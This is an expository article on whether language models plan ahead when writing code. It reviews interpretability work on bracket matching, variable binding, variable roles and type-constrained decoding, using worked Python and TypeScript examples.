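# Whether code generation requires planning and lookahead in language models

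## What counts as planning when a model writes code

A language model writes a program as it writes any other text, one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, or a run of symbols such as ")))". At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, one token is added to the end of the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. It cannot go back and change earlier tokens. Programs seem awkward to write this way because their parts depend on one another in both directions, and an early line may be right only because of a line not yet written. Researchers who study the inside of language models have therefore asked whether code generation requires planning, meaning that the model represents a later part of the program in advance and prepares for it while writing.

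Four lines of Python are enough to show the difficulty.

```python
def combine(nums):
    acc = 1
    for n in nums: acc *= n
    return acc
```

The function multiplies the numbers in a list. The starting value of `1` on the second line is correct because the third line multiplies. If the third line added instead, the starting value would have to be `0`. A model that writes from left to right has to choose the starting value before it writes the operator.

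A model that outputs only the next token could still plan ahead. These models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, at every token position. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes two main components: layers that process information within each position, and attention layers that move information between positions. The hidden state at the `=` on line two can therefore contain information that does not help predict the next token but that a later position can retrieve. Training can favour this, because an error on a later token adjusts the weights behind every earlier hidden state that fed into the prediction. Whether models plan this way when they write code is an empirical question, and a surprisingly difficult one to answer.

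### What the past settles and what it leaves open

A *backward-looking constraint* is a requirement on a token that depends only on text already written. A *forward-looking constraint* is one that depends on text not yet written. The table below goes through `combine` token by token, leaving out line breaks and indentation, for the case where no comment, request or other text comes before the function.

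| Line | Token | Does earlier text settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `def`, `combine` | No. Both are free choices. |
| 1 | `(` | Yes. The grammar asks for it after the function's name. |
| 1 | `nums` | No. The name is free, though later lines must copy it. |
| 1 | `)` | No, forward-looking. A comma would be right if the body needed a second argument. |
| 1 | `:` | Yes, by grammar. |
| 2 | `acc` | No. Another free name. |
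| 2 | `=` | Yes. A new name needs a value before the code can use it. |
| 2 | `1` | No, forward-looking. It depends on the operator on line 3. |
| 3 | `for`, `n` | No. There are other ways through a list, and other names. |
| 3 | `in` | Yes, by grammar. |
| 3 | `nums`, `:` | Yes. Only one list is in reach, and the grammar wants the colon. |
| 3 | `acc` | Yes. Line 2 set it up as the running value. |
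| 3 | `*=` | Yes, once the `1` is there. Adding would leave the sum one too high. |
| 3 | `n` | Yes. It is the loop's own variable. |
| 4 | `return`, `acc` | Yes. The result still has to leave the function. |

Eleven of the nineteen tokens follow more or less closely from the earlier text, six are free choices, and two depend on code that comes later. (A "yes" sometimes means only that the earlier text strongly suggests the token, since a programmer could have written the body differently.) Most of the work is keeping track of which brackets are open, which names are in use, and what each name holds. The closing parenthesis on line one is a mixed case because the earlier text determines which kind of bracket must close, but not whether to close it there.

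The direction of a constraint comes from the order of writing and is not fixed to the token. Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, use a function that begins `def palindrome(s:` and needs a type for its argument. The expected answer is `str`, and the reason lies in the body, which reverses `s` and compares it with itself. From left to right, that is a forward-looking constraint. But many code models also learn to fill gaps. In that format the text after the gap moves in front of it and the model writes the missing piece last, so the body is already there and the same `str` has become a backward-looking matter. (The name `palindrome` gives a good deal away in either order.)

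A prompt has a similar effect. In experiments on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with tests, Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, put the problem description and test cases before the space for the solution. If `combine` came with the test `assert combine([2, 3, 4]) == 24`, a model could work out the multiplication, and therefore the `1`, before writing any of the function. If the function were named `product`, its first line would also strongly hint at the second.

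Suppose there is no prompt. A model might write `1` because running values in its training data often start at 1, then write `*=` on line three because a `1` is already there. This is *improvisation*, choosing each token when it is due with no earlier commitment to it. The model would produce the same four correct lines as a planning model, so no test suite could distinguish the two. A forward-looking constraint shows where planning would be useful, but evidence that planning took place has to come from the hidden states.

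### Reading and changing hidden states

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) write **h** with two indices, ℓ for the layer and *i* for the position. It is convenient to picture these vectors as a grid, with one vector for each layer at each token. Every method below reads or edits vectors in that grid.

A single number in a cell seldom has a clear meaning on its own. Tahimic and Cheng give the example of a neuron that might fire for Python syntax, academic citations and Korean text. Researchers therefore train a *sparse autoencoder*, an auxiliary network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions drawn from a much larger dictionary. (A *transcoder* does something similar for how one component in a layer turns its input into its output.) A direction that tends to stand for one concept is called a *feature*. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, Tahimic and Cheng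 used a dictionary eight times as wide as the hidden state and found a feature whose activity just before the solution begins correlates with the code failing its tests.

One way to find out what such a direction represents, using little computation, is the *logit lens*. The last step of a language model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix to get a score for each vocabulary item. Applying the same matrix to a feature's direction, or to a hidden state from a middle layer, gives a list of the tokens that it promotes. For the failing-code feature, that list contained several spellings of `None` and the Japanese for "none". *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The lens can also mislead: another of Tahimic and Cheng's features promoted mostly spaces, tabs and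 comments, yet strengthening it sometimes changed the algorithm that the model wrote.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a hidden state. In its simplest form, it computes softmax(*W***h** + *b*). *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) trained probes to predict from a coding agent's hidden state whether its program was well formed. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. A flexible enough probe can also score well by memorising labels.

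In *steering*, the experimenter adds a multiple of some direction to the hidden state during generation, **h** + α**v**, or subtracts it, and observes what changes. Gemma-2-2B's attempt at `char_frequency`, a function meant to count how often each character occurs in a string, was the single line `return dict.fromkeys(string, 0)`, which gives every character a count of zero. When one feature was strengthened, the model wrote a loop that counted the characters. But the same intervention repaired only 4.04% of the faulty programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. Tahimic and Cheng steered with a different feature at about ten times the strength, and the model's function for the volume of a sphere degenerated into a string of 8s. At that setting even an irrelevant control feature ruined the output, so a program's collapse under steering is poor evidence that the feature has a particular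 role.

*Activation patching* replaces a hidden state in one run with the one from another run. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) did this on tiny programs such as `b = 8`, `q = b`, `z = q`, where the model must give the value of `z`. If patching in a hidden state from a run with a different number changes the answer to that number, the replaced state was carrying the value. In this program, the states that mattered were on the right-hand side of each assignment and at the final query, so they traced the chain from `z` back to the 8. This experiment tested looking back, but the same method can test for lookahead if the patched state comes before the token it is supposed to control.

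### Forward and backward planning

The contrast between planning and improvisation, as researchers now use it, owes much to Lindsey and colleagues, who studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, finds its rhymes. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned it into a definition with two conditions, and the definition carries over to code without change. Given an input of *n* tokens, a model is planning if it has an internal representation of a token or concept *t* that meets both of these:

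- *Forward planning*: the representation causes the model to output *t* at some position *n* + *k*, where *k* is greater than 1. The very next token does not count.
- *Backward planning*: the representation also causes the model to write a context that licenses *t*, in other words one into which *t* fits.

In the `combine` example, suppose the hidden state at the `=` on line two contains a feature that the logit lens reads as `*=`, and an experimenter suppresses it. If the model still writes `1` and `*=`, the feature was not being used, at least for this purpose. If the `1` stays but the operator on line three changes, there was forward planning without backward planning. If the `1` becomes a `0` and the operator changes to match, both forward and backward planning seem to be present. However, a `0` on line two would itself make `+=` more likely on line three, through improvisation alone.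 To rule this out, the experimenter would put the `1` back by hand and check whether the operator still changes.

Under this definition, a model may still be planning when the prompt settles both tokens, because it may use the prompt to work out the later `*=` and then use the `*=` to choose the `1`. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of choosing between "a" and "an" before a profession that the prompt describes but does not name. This is planning because the model uses the description to work out the profession, a word that comes later in the text, and then uses the profession to choose the article.

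*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) draws nearly the same distinction, but it defines forward planning as the creation of the early representation and requires a causal effect only for "successful" planning. A representation that encodes a later word but has no effect on it can therefore count as forward planning under this definition, though not under Hanna and Ameisen's. Results that seem to conflict may reflect this difference.

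Hanna and Ameisen insist on causal evidence because a probe can succeed where there is no planning. Some earlier researchers had treated it as a sign of planning when a probe could read a future token, or a trait of the future text, from a hidden state. But a probe could probably predict many future tokens of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though each number follows from the one before and the model needs no plan. Their other example shows that a causal test is also insufficient if it checks only whether a representation affects the later token. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already have a representation of "Austin" active at the word "Texas", and removing it may stop "Austin" from appearing later. But the model can predict the next word, "is", without knowing the name of the capital, so there was no backward planning unless the "Austin" representation helped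 to produce "is". Such cases are common in code. A probe may well be able to read the closing `return acc` of a function from the moment `acc` gets its first value, simply because functions with a running value tend to end that way.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested the objection. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. Using the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the new sentence began, a probe could predict which of four common animals would appear. Its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) was 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama-3-8B and near 0.6 or lower for the Qwen3 models. They then replaced the hidden states at that position, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The other animal appeared in under 10% of cases for every model they patched.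 The sentences also did little to prepare for their animals, since a description such as "small, curious" fits almost any creature. The failed patch is limited evidence against planning, because the choice of animal could rest on information at several positions and they replaced only one. It does show that a probe can predict a later word even when there is little sign that the model is working towards it.

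Ma and Rui found the same gap in rhyme and named its two sides. A cell of the grid holds a *planning-compatible representation* if a probe can decode the coming word there much better than elsewhere, and it is a *causally active planning site* only if patching it redirects the output. Probes at the line break before a rhyming line did well in the largest models of three families, but patching there had a substantial effect in only one model. Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may collect information about the rhyme through attention, but that nothing later in the computation uses it from there.

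In discussions of code, "planning" can also mean writing a plan down, either as a comment that lists the steps or as reasoning before the program. Maar and colleagues call this explicit planning. Later tokens can depend on a written plan in the same way they depend on any earlier text. Such a plan is very different from what Hanna and Ameisen define, which is an unwritten representation of one later token.

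A model may also form an expectation about a whole program before writing it. The probes in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* weakly predicted the outcome of an agent's later edits, up to 50 steps ahead. Before the first token of the solution, Tahimic and Cheng's failing-code feature weakly predicted whether the program would be good, with an AUROC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. Such predictions are not enough to show planning, because a hidden state may encode that a task is hard, and so that failure is likely, without containing any of the code to come. To count as planning, the expectation would have to shape the tokens the model writes along the way. The repaired `char_frequency` does not show this, because the repair and the prediction came from different features.

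### The competing answers

The case for saying that code needs planning is that early tokens often have to fit what comes later. A prose writer can usually change the end of a sentence to fit its beginning, but in a program the task often fixes the later part, so a wrong starting value or a missing argument is hard to work around. On this argument, a model that regularly gets such tokens right must have some information about what comes later. The argument is strongest where the only practical way to find the early token is to work out the later one first. It is weak wherever the prompt or habit offers a shortcut, and `combine` offers several. The word "needs" is also ambiguous. If suppressing a plan makes the program fail, that shows that this model depended on planning for this program, but not that the task is impossible without planning.

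The rival view is that bookkeeping and improvisation are enough. The table and the way models learn both give this view some support. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, because a model must learn both to represent a later token and to prepare for it in a way that suits the context, and that models may learn to plan only after they run out of easier ways to reduce their errors. Ordinary pretraining may further weaken the pressure to plan. The model predicts each token of a human-written text given the true text so far, even where it would have written something else. When it learns to predict `*=`, the correct `1` is already in place, so a failure to prepare produces one wrong token instead of a broken program. Reinforcement learning should create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own earlier output.

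Kambhampati and co-authors argue that a system that spends constant time on each token cannot do principled reasoning by itself. Maar and colleagues cite this argument and reply that short-range planning does not require such reasoning. People are bad at planning in general but still plan a few words ahead when they speak.

An intermediate view is that models plan only sometimes. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, found that Gemma-2-2B switches between planning and improvisation on similar Python tasks, and even from one token to the next. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the other half lacked a plan or their tools had missed it. Hanna and Ameisen expect a model to learn planning for some common patterns and not others, depending on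 its size and on how much each pattern contributes to its training error. If they are right, whether models plan when they write code has to be asked separately for closing brackets, declared names and starting values, and the answer for one model may not hold for another.

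## Closing brackets

The code already written determines the kind and number of brackets that must close, so a closing bracket isn't good evidence of planning, even when it comes long after the bracket it matches. For example, the unfinished line `print(str(str(123` needs three closing parentheses because it has three open ones. A compiler can check brackets with a *stack*, a list to which it adds each opening bracket and from which it removes the latest one when it reaches a closing bracket.

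| Text so far | Stack | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| `print(` | `(` | 1 |
| `print(str(` | `( (` | 2 |
| `print(str(str(` | `( ( (` | 3 |
| `print(str(str(123` | `( ( (` | 3 |
| `print(str(str(123)))` | empty | 0 |

The last column shows the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) call this the *depth* in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*. With a single kind of bracket, a counter for the depth can replace the stack. The line needs three closing brackets because it has three opening brackets and no closing ones. With several kinds, a counter is not enough. The line `print(tuple([2` also has a depth of 3, but it has to end in `]))`.

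The earlier code does not determine when the brackets close, since `123` could continue with another digit or with `+ 1`. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (Miller, Rai and Yao, 2025) therefore uses bracket experiments in which a comment above each line of code states what the line should print.

A program that contains `print(` needs a closing bracket later, so a probe that predicts the bracket from the hidden state is no better evidence of planning than a probe that predicts the next even number in 0, 2, 4, 6. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits a model's weights into small components, describes two that seem to fire whenever a left bracket is unclosed. They could be predicting a closing bracket or recording an open one, and both descriptions fit the same positions. Suppressing such a component might well stop the model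 from closing the bracket. As in the "Austin" example, that would show planning only if the component also affected a token before the closing bracket, and `print(str(str(123` has no obvious candidate for such a token.

### Matching brackets by looking back

Theorists study this problem through *Dyck languages*, the sets of all correctly nested strings made from a given number of bracket types. Hahn proved in 2020 that transformers with hard attention, in which each attention head reads from a single position, cannot recognise these languages if the nesting can be arbitrarily deep. For any fixed maximum depth *D*, however, Yao and colleagues constructed a network with *D* + 1 layers that recognises valid strings, and another with only two layers that generates them.

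The two-layer network works as follows:

1. In the first layer, an attention head spreads its attention evenly over the text so far, counting +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. At position *i* this gives the average *d*/*i*, where *d* is the depth. The rest of the layer removes the division by *i* and turns the depth into an angle, so that positions at equal depth are easy to match.
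2. In the second layer, a head attends to the most recent opening bracket that has the same depth as the current position. This is the top of the stack, and its type determines which bracket can close next.

In the string `[()`, for example, the depths are 1, 2 and 1. The latest opening bracket at depth 1 is the `[`, so the next closing bracket must be `]`.

This network has no access to later tokens and does not represent them, yet it can generate every valid string up to the depth limit. Matching brackets therefore does not require planning, at least at the depths that ordinary code reaches. Such networks can also learn the task from examples. Yao and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings with up to 128 bracket types and a depth of up to 15. The networks closed brackets correctly more than 99.9% of the time on new strings of the lengths seen in training, and more than 94%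 of the time on longer ones.

Trained networks also appear to do the job by looking back. *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (2020) reported that they attend to the correct preceding symbol. *SMolLM* (2026) adds causal evidence from a small model that writes molecules as strings. Removing one attention head in its first pass raised bracket errors by 23 percentage points and left the other types of error at their usual level. (In an even smaller model, no single head had this role.)

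### Brackets that share a token

Tokenizers bring back a small amount of lookahead. They often merge neighbouring punctuation marks into one token, such as `)))`, so the model must choose the length of the whole run at once. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the end of a punctuation mark in Python code falls inside a token 68% of the time with the Qwen 3 and Llama 3 tokenizers, and 25% of the time with Gemma's.

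A model cannot safely avoid the choice by writing one bracket at a time. In its training data, `)))` is nearly always a single token, so a lone `)` is evidence that no second bracket follows. Xu and colleagues measured this effect by asking models to repeat code and supplying the first part of the answer. Accuracy was 88% to nearly 100% when that part ended at a token boundary, but 4% to 7% when it ended inside a token, for example after the `)` of `):`.

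The correct number of closing brackets can depend on what comes after them. In `print(str(str(123)), end="")`, the argument `end=""` stops `print` from adding a newline. A model that is going to write this argument must choose `))` after `123`, because `)))` would close the call to `print` too early. This could involve planning if a representation of `end` were already active at `123` and reduced the number of brackets. But improvisation would produce the same line if the model chose `))` because it is a common pattern and only then selected `end`.

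The same merging affects the function `combine` from the previous section. Its first line ends in `):`, which is a single token in Qwen 3, so the model closes the argument list and writes the colon in one step.

Opening brackets can depend on their contents too. In `def main():`, the token `():` commits the model to a function without arguments. In `reverse_words(s)`, the tokenizer joins the bracket to the argument's name. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes tokens that join a bracket to the quotation mark after it. Hanna and Ameisen's definition excludes the very next token, so choosing several characters together as one token does not count as planning. Brackets that group terms are a more serious candidate. In `(a + b) * c`, the opening bracket is needed only because a multiplication comes after the sum. The formula for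 tetrahedral numbers, discussed in a later section, raises the same issue.

### How models get brackets wrong

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied bracket errors in seven models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Each prompt consisted of a comment such as `#print the string 454` and an unfinished line such as `print(str(str(454`. The model had to supply the closing brackets as one token. Four sub-tasks called for one, two, three or four brackets, and each had 350 examples for analysing the model, 150 for tuning and 150 for testing. The models scored as follows:

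| Model | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100% | 100% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 99% | 100% | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

Every model scored perfectly on one and two brackets, except CodeLlama-7b, which lost a single point. Scores on longer runs of brackets were extreme partly because the prompts within a sub-task differ only in their three-digit number, so a model that gets one wrong is likely to get most of them wrong. This may be why GPT-2 XL scored 0% on three brackets while smaller versions did fairly well.

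To find the cause, Rai and colleagues applied the logit lens to each attention head and each neuron in the layers between them. They recorded which of the four closing tokens each one's output favoured at the last position, and counted a head or neuron as accurate on a sub-task if it favoured the correct token at least 70% of the time. Of the 1,024 heads in CodeLlama-7b, 27 were accurate on one sub-task, six on two, and only one, head 0 in layer 30 (L30H0), on all four. L30H0 scored almost 100% on every sub-task, above the full model's average of 96%. It attends mainly to the name of a function whose bracket is still open. Rai and colleagues report that this is the first such name, while Miller and colleagues report that it is the innermost.

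One head can outperform the whole model because the final scores are sums of contributions from many heads and neurons, most of which are less reliable. For example, one neuron in layer 19 can raise either the score of `)` or the scores of both `)))` and `))))`. When the line needs four brackets, the neuron therefore also raises the score of the wrong token `)))`. Rai and colleagues call this *noisy promotion*. They found a few heads and neurons that reliably raised the correct token's score, but none that raised a token's score only when it was correct.

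They then tried to repair the models by strengthening the more reliable heads. They ranked heads by how many sub-tasks each handled and how cleanly each promoted the right token, then multiplied the output of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL from 0% to about 100% on both three and four brackets. Strengthening sixty brought every model to about 100% on all sub-tasks, except GPT-2 Small on four brackets. Scores on one and two brackets stayed almost perfect, so the repair did not simply make the models favour longer runs of brackets. It also did little harm to other coding: on HumanEval, a set of Python problems with tests, strengthening twenty heads changed CodeLlama-7b's score from 30.5% to 29.9% and raised Llama2-7b's from 11.6% to 17.1%.

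Miller and colleagues had earlier tested CodeLlama-7b on 168 more varied prompts, with between 2 and 12 opening brackets. Some prompts already contained closing brackets, so the model had to work out how many were still missing. It got 88% right, including every prompt that needed two or four closing brackets. All 20 failures came on prompts that needed three closing brackets and contained nine to eleven opening ones. Prompts that needed four closing brackets never had more than eight opening ones. The errors therefore seem to depend on how many brackets the model has to count, not how many it has to write. Miller and colleagues also suggest that counting is the difficulty. They found an attention head, L27H24, that tracks the open brackets correctly but always promotes `))`, which helps when two brackets are missing and hurts otherwise.

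### Faulty counting or missing lookahead

Missing lookahead does not seem to have caused these errors. The prompts in both studies already contain everything needed for the right answer, and the repair by Rai and colleagues worked by strengthening heads already in the model, not by adding information about later code. In most of the failing models, some heads promoted the right answer but the others outweighed them. The repair does not show exactly what the successful heads compute. Because the prompts are so uniform, a head could succeed by counting the word `str` instead of the brackets.

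Gao and colleagues provide more direct evidence of faulty counting. They trained small transformers on Python with almost all weights fixed at zero, which makes the remaining connections easier to trace. In one task, a model had to close a simple list with `]` or a nested list with `]]`. It first marked each opening bracket, then averaged the marks over all the text so far, and chose `]]` if the average was above a threshold.

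This method predicts two kinds of mistake, and Gao and colleagues found both. Unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list raised the average, and the model wrongly chose `]]`. Making a nested list very long lowered the average, and the model wrongly chose `]`. Ordinary transformers of similar ability also failed on long lists. The network designed by Yao and colleagues starts with a similar average but avoids the second mistake by correcting for the length of the text.

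An older test isolates counting differently. Wang (2024), in *Guiding Large Language Models to Generate Computer-Parsable Content*, gave models a string of opening brackets followed by the same number of closing brackets and measured the probability that they would add another closing bracket. This probability passed 95% at a string length of 20 characters for the smallest GPT-2 and 282 characters for Gemma 7B. The string was already balanced, so a failure to foresee later text cannot explain the mistake.

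These experiments explain the errors they produced, but they cover only cases where the preceding code determines the answer. They do not test whether models choose the right run of closing brackets before an argument such as `end=""`, where lookahead could matter.

Newer models rarely make syntax errors in familiar languages. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), GPT-4 made syntax errors in 27% of its attempts to annotate programs for a verifier, and Claude Opus 4.5 in only 1%, even though the count included type errors and unresolved names. On larger projects, some models still often write code that fails to build. *RoadmapBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can upgrade software from one version to another, attributed 5 of Claude Opus 4.7's 136 failed subtasks to build errors, compared with 116 of 303 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

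Strong models still struggle with syntax in languages they have rarely seen. In *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), between 70% and 100% of GPT-5.4's programs in the most obscure languages failed before they could run. *CangjieBench* (2026) found that about 83% of GPT-5's failed programs in Cangjie, a little-documented language, used syntax borrowed from other languages. When the prompt included a grammar reference, the share fell to about 30%. A grammar reference contains no information about the rest of the program, so many of these errors must come from not knowing the language.

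None of these figures is for brackets alone. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, sorted more than 50,000 failed compilations by cause but dropped the category for missing delimiters because it was too fine-grained. The basic mistakes they emphasise are undeclared variables, missing imports and mismatched types.

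## Names, types and declarations

Reusing a name that a program has already declared depends on earlier code. To write `return acc` at the end of `combine`, the model has to find the name introduced on line two, and it may also have to recall what the name stands for. Programmers call the link between a name and its value a *binding*. Choosing how to declare a name can be harder, because the right declaration sometimes depends on how later lines use it.

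### Looking up a name

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a small transformer from scratch to follow variable bindings. Each program had 16 assignments, such as `b = 8` or `q = b`, and a last line naming the variable whose value the model had to give. Finding the value took up to four steps, and irrelevant assignments were included as distractors. After a period of guessing, the model learned to pick a number from the first or second line, which gave 56% accuracy because long chains tend to start there. Much later it learned to follow the chain of assignments, and its accuracy passed 99.9%. The fully trained model still uses the earlier shortcut when the answer is on the first line, taking it directly from there.

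The fully trained model stores names and numbers in different parts of the hidden state. Replacing only the ten directions that carried the number changed the answer as intended in 92% of cases, and replacing only the 26 that carried the name did so in 87%.

The model also does some of the computation before it reaches the question. Information in this transformer flows only from left to right, so the hidden states at `q = b` cannot depend on which variable the last line will query. Yet the patching experiment described earlier showed that these states already carry the value of `q`. This computation prepares for a possible question without predicting what it will be. Some apparent lookahead in code may be the same kind of preparation.

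Large pretrained models bind names to values too. According to Wu, Geiger and Millière, Feng and Steinhardt found that sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA models attach matching vectors, called *binding IDs*, to a thing and to its attributes. Davies and colleagues traced the lookup of variable values in LLaMA-13B to nine attention heads and one other component.

A variable also has a role in its program. The `acc` in `combine` accumulates the effect of many values, while a loop counter steps through predictable ones. The role depends on later lines, so a model that plans might represent it as soon as it writes the name. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, trained probes for eleven such roles on real code, then edited programs so that a variable lost its role. The probe scored the original above the edited version 79% to 92% of the time at the end of the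 relevant statement, depending on the model, but only 50% to 59% of the time at the name itself.

Where the edit comes after the name, the two versions are identical up to the name, so the model's hidden states there are also identical and no probe could tell them apart. The low figure is therefore not evidence against planning. A fair test would read the hidden states while the model writes its own code.

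Vasson and colleagues intervened on features for variable roles while Gemma models wrote solutions to MBPP problems. Strengthening a role's feature produced the missing role in at most 19% of cases. Removing the feature often removed the role, but usually broke the program too. In Gemma 3 12B, the role disappeared in 131 of 187 cases, and only 15 of those programs passed their tests. Intervening on random directions changed a role in a passing program about as often. These results give little evidence that a model chooses a variable's role and then writes code to fit it.

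### Programs that can still be completed

An ordinary compiler is little help in judging a half-written program, since it rejects almost anything unfinished. A better question is whether some continuation would make the program valid. If *L* is the set of all valid programs, its *prefix language* is

*L*ᵖ = { *s* : *s* ∘ *s*′ ∈ *L* for some string *s*′ },

where ∘ joins two strings. The text `print(str(12` is in the prefix language of Python because `))` completes it. The text `print)` is not, because nothing can. *ChopChop* (2025) treats this as a *realizability* problem, which asks whether a set of possible programs contains any that has the required property.

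*Constrained decoding* uses the prefix language to filter what a model writes. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, applied it to TypeScript, a version of JavaScript whose compiler checks types. Their method works as follows:

1. The model assigns a probability to every token, and the decoder samples one.
2. A checker tests whether the program with this token added is still in the prefix language.
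3. If it is, the token stays. A token that ends the program stays only if the program is already valid.
4. Otherwise the decoder sets the token's probability to zero and samples again from the rest.

Their example is a function that tests whether a string holds an integer. The model has written this much:

```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
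```

| Next piece | Accepted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `;` | No | The call to `parseInt` is still open. |
| `ber` | No | It would spell `number`, and the program has no variable of that name. |
| `()` | No | `num` is a number, and a program cannot call a number. |
| `, 10)` | No | The comma would end the first argument while it is a number. `parseInt` needs a string. |
| `.toString()` | Yes | It turns the number into a string. |

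A grammar-only checker would reject `;` and accept the rest. Without the type checker, CodeLlama 34B generated `, 10)` and the program did not compile. With the type checker, it generated `.toString()`.

To decide whether `parseInt(num` can still be completed with correct types, the checker has to consider code that has not been written yet. `num` is a number and `parseInt` takes a string, so the checker searches for a route from `number` to `string` in a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations that turn one type into another. Adding a number leads from `number` back to `number`. The member `toString` leads to a function that returns a string, and calling that function leads to `string`. Because this route exists, `parseInt(num` can still be completed.

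The same method covers half-written names. If a program declares `x` as a number and `xy` as a string, a lone `x` could still be either name. The search skips very complicated types to ensure that it finishes, so it sometimes rejects a valid program.

A search outside the model does the lookahead. This is weaker than planning, because the search only establishes that a good ending exists and does not commit the model to a particular one.

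Mündler and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP. On average, syntax accounted for 6% of the compilation errors and failed type checks for 94%. When the models wrote functions from a description, the type checker reduced compilation errors by 75% on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP. A perfect syntax checker would have reduced them by 9% and 5%. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms when models wrote new functions or translated existing ones from Python. For example, Qwen2.5 32B went from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval.

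These gains do not measure how much lookahead the models lacked. The line just above had already fixed the type of `num`, so the model wrote `, 10)` because it failed to use the code already written. In another case, Gemma 2 2B called `split()` with no argument, which Python allows and TypeScript does not. DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a function called `largest_divisor` whose loop could finish without returning anything. The checker prevented the model from closing the function, and the model added `return 1`. Even in that case, the rule against closing the function depended only on the return type and the statements already written.

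The checker accepted Gemma 2 2B's first choice of token 99.4% of the time, so the model nearly always kept its program completable without help. But most tokens in a short function are easy, and a model that followed learned patterns without planning ahead could score as well.

In a later test of the same six models, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) found that the type checker usually lowered functional correctness. At the lowest temperature, which makes sampling least random, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of the HumanEval problems without the checker and 72.3% with it. These results may differ from the earlier ones largely because Mündler and colleagues used the checker only when a program generated without it failed to compile.

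Biagiola and colleagues attribute the harm to the checker rejecting valid programs. One example is a *forward reference*, the use of something defined on a later line. TypeScript allows a function to call a helper defined further down, but the checker rejects the call. The model then had to generate continuations to which it assigned low probability, and it sometimes ran out of time or tokens before finishing.

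A model makes a forward reference when it calls a function that it has yet to write. The call may reflect a plan, but the model can also supply the definition later without one, because the function's name is already in the text and its definition is missing. Only the step of writing the call could have involved planning.

### Declarations that depend on later code

In JavaScript, `const` declares a name that later code cannot reassign, and `let` declares one that it can, so choosing between them depends on code that has not been written yet. Several other declarations also depend on later code, but most of them have a hedge, meaning a choice that is safe whatever comes later.

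| Declaration | What decides it | Hedge | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| `const` or `let` in JavaScript | Whether later code reassigns the name | Always write `let` | The code no longer guarantees that a fixed value stays fixed. |
| `let` or `let mut` in Rust | Whether later code changes the value | Always write `let mut` | The compiler warns about each needless `mut`. |
| `def` or `async def` in Python | Whether the body uses `await` | Always write `async def` | Every caller has to wait for the result in a special way. |
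| Imports at the top of a file | Which libraries the code uses | Import too much, or add an import later | The file fills with unused imports, or its imports are scattered. |
| A parameter list in Python | Which inputs the body needs | Accept anything with `*args, **kwargs` | The header no longer tells callers what to pass, and mistakes surface only when the code runs. |

These declarations are poor tests of planning because a model can hedge by always writing `let`. Its programs then run and pass their tests whether or not it foresaw a reassignment. A sensible mixture of `const` and `let` is not conclusive either, because once `const` is in the text, the model can look back at it and avoid reassigning that name. A starting value of `1` similarly makes `*=` more likely later. The TypeScript checker also works this way, allowing `const` and then blocking any later assignment to the name.

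In `let total = 0`, both the name and the zero suggest that the value will change, but the model has to choose `let` before it writes either. If a representation of `total` led it to choose `let`, that would meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions over a very short distance, much like the choice between "a" and "an". But a request to add up a list might also make `let` likely by itself, so a later section describes a controlled test built on this pair.

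Rust code that needs a new value can also declare the name again with another `let`, which hides the old binding for the rest of the block. This does not work for a running total, because a declaration inside a loop does not carry over to the next iteration.

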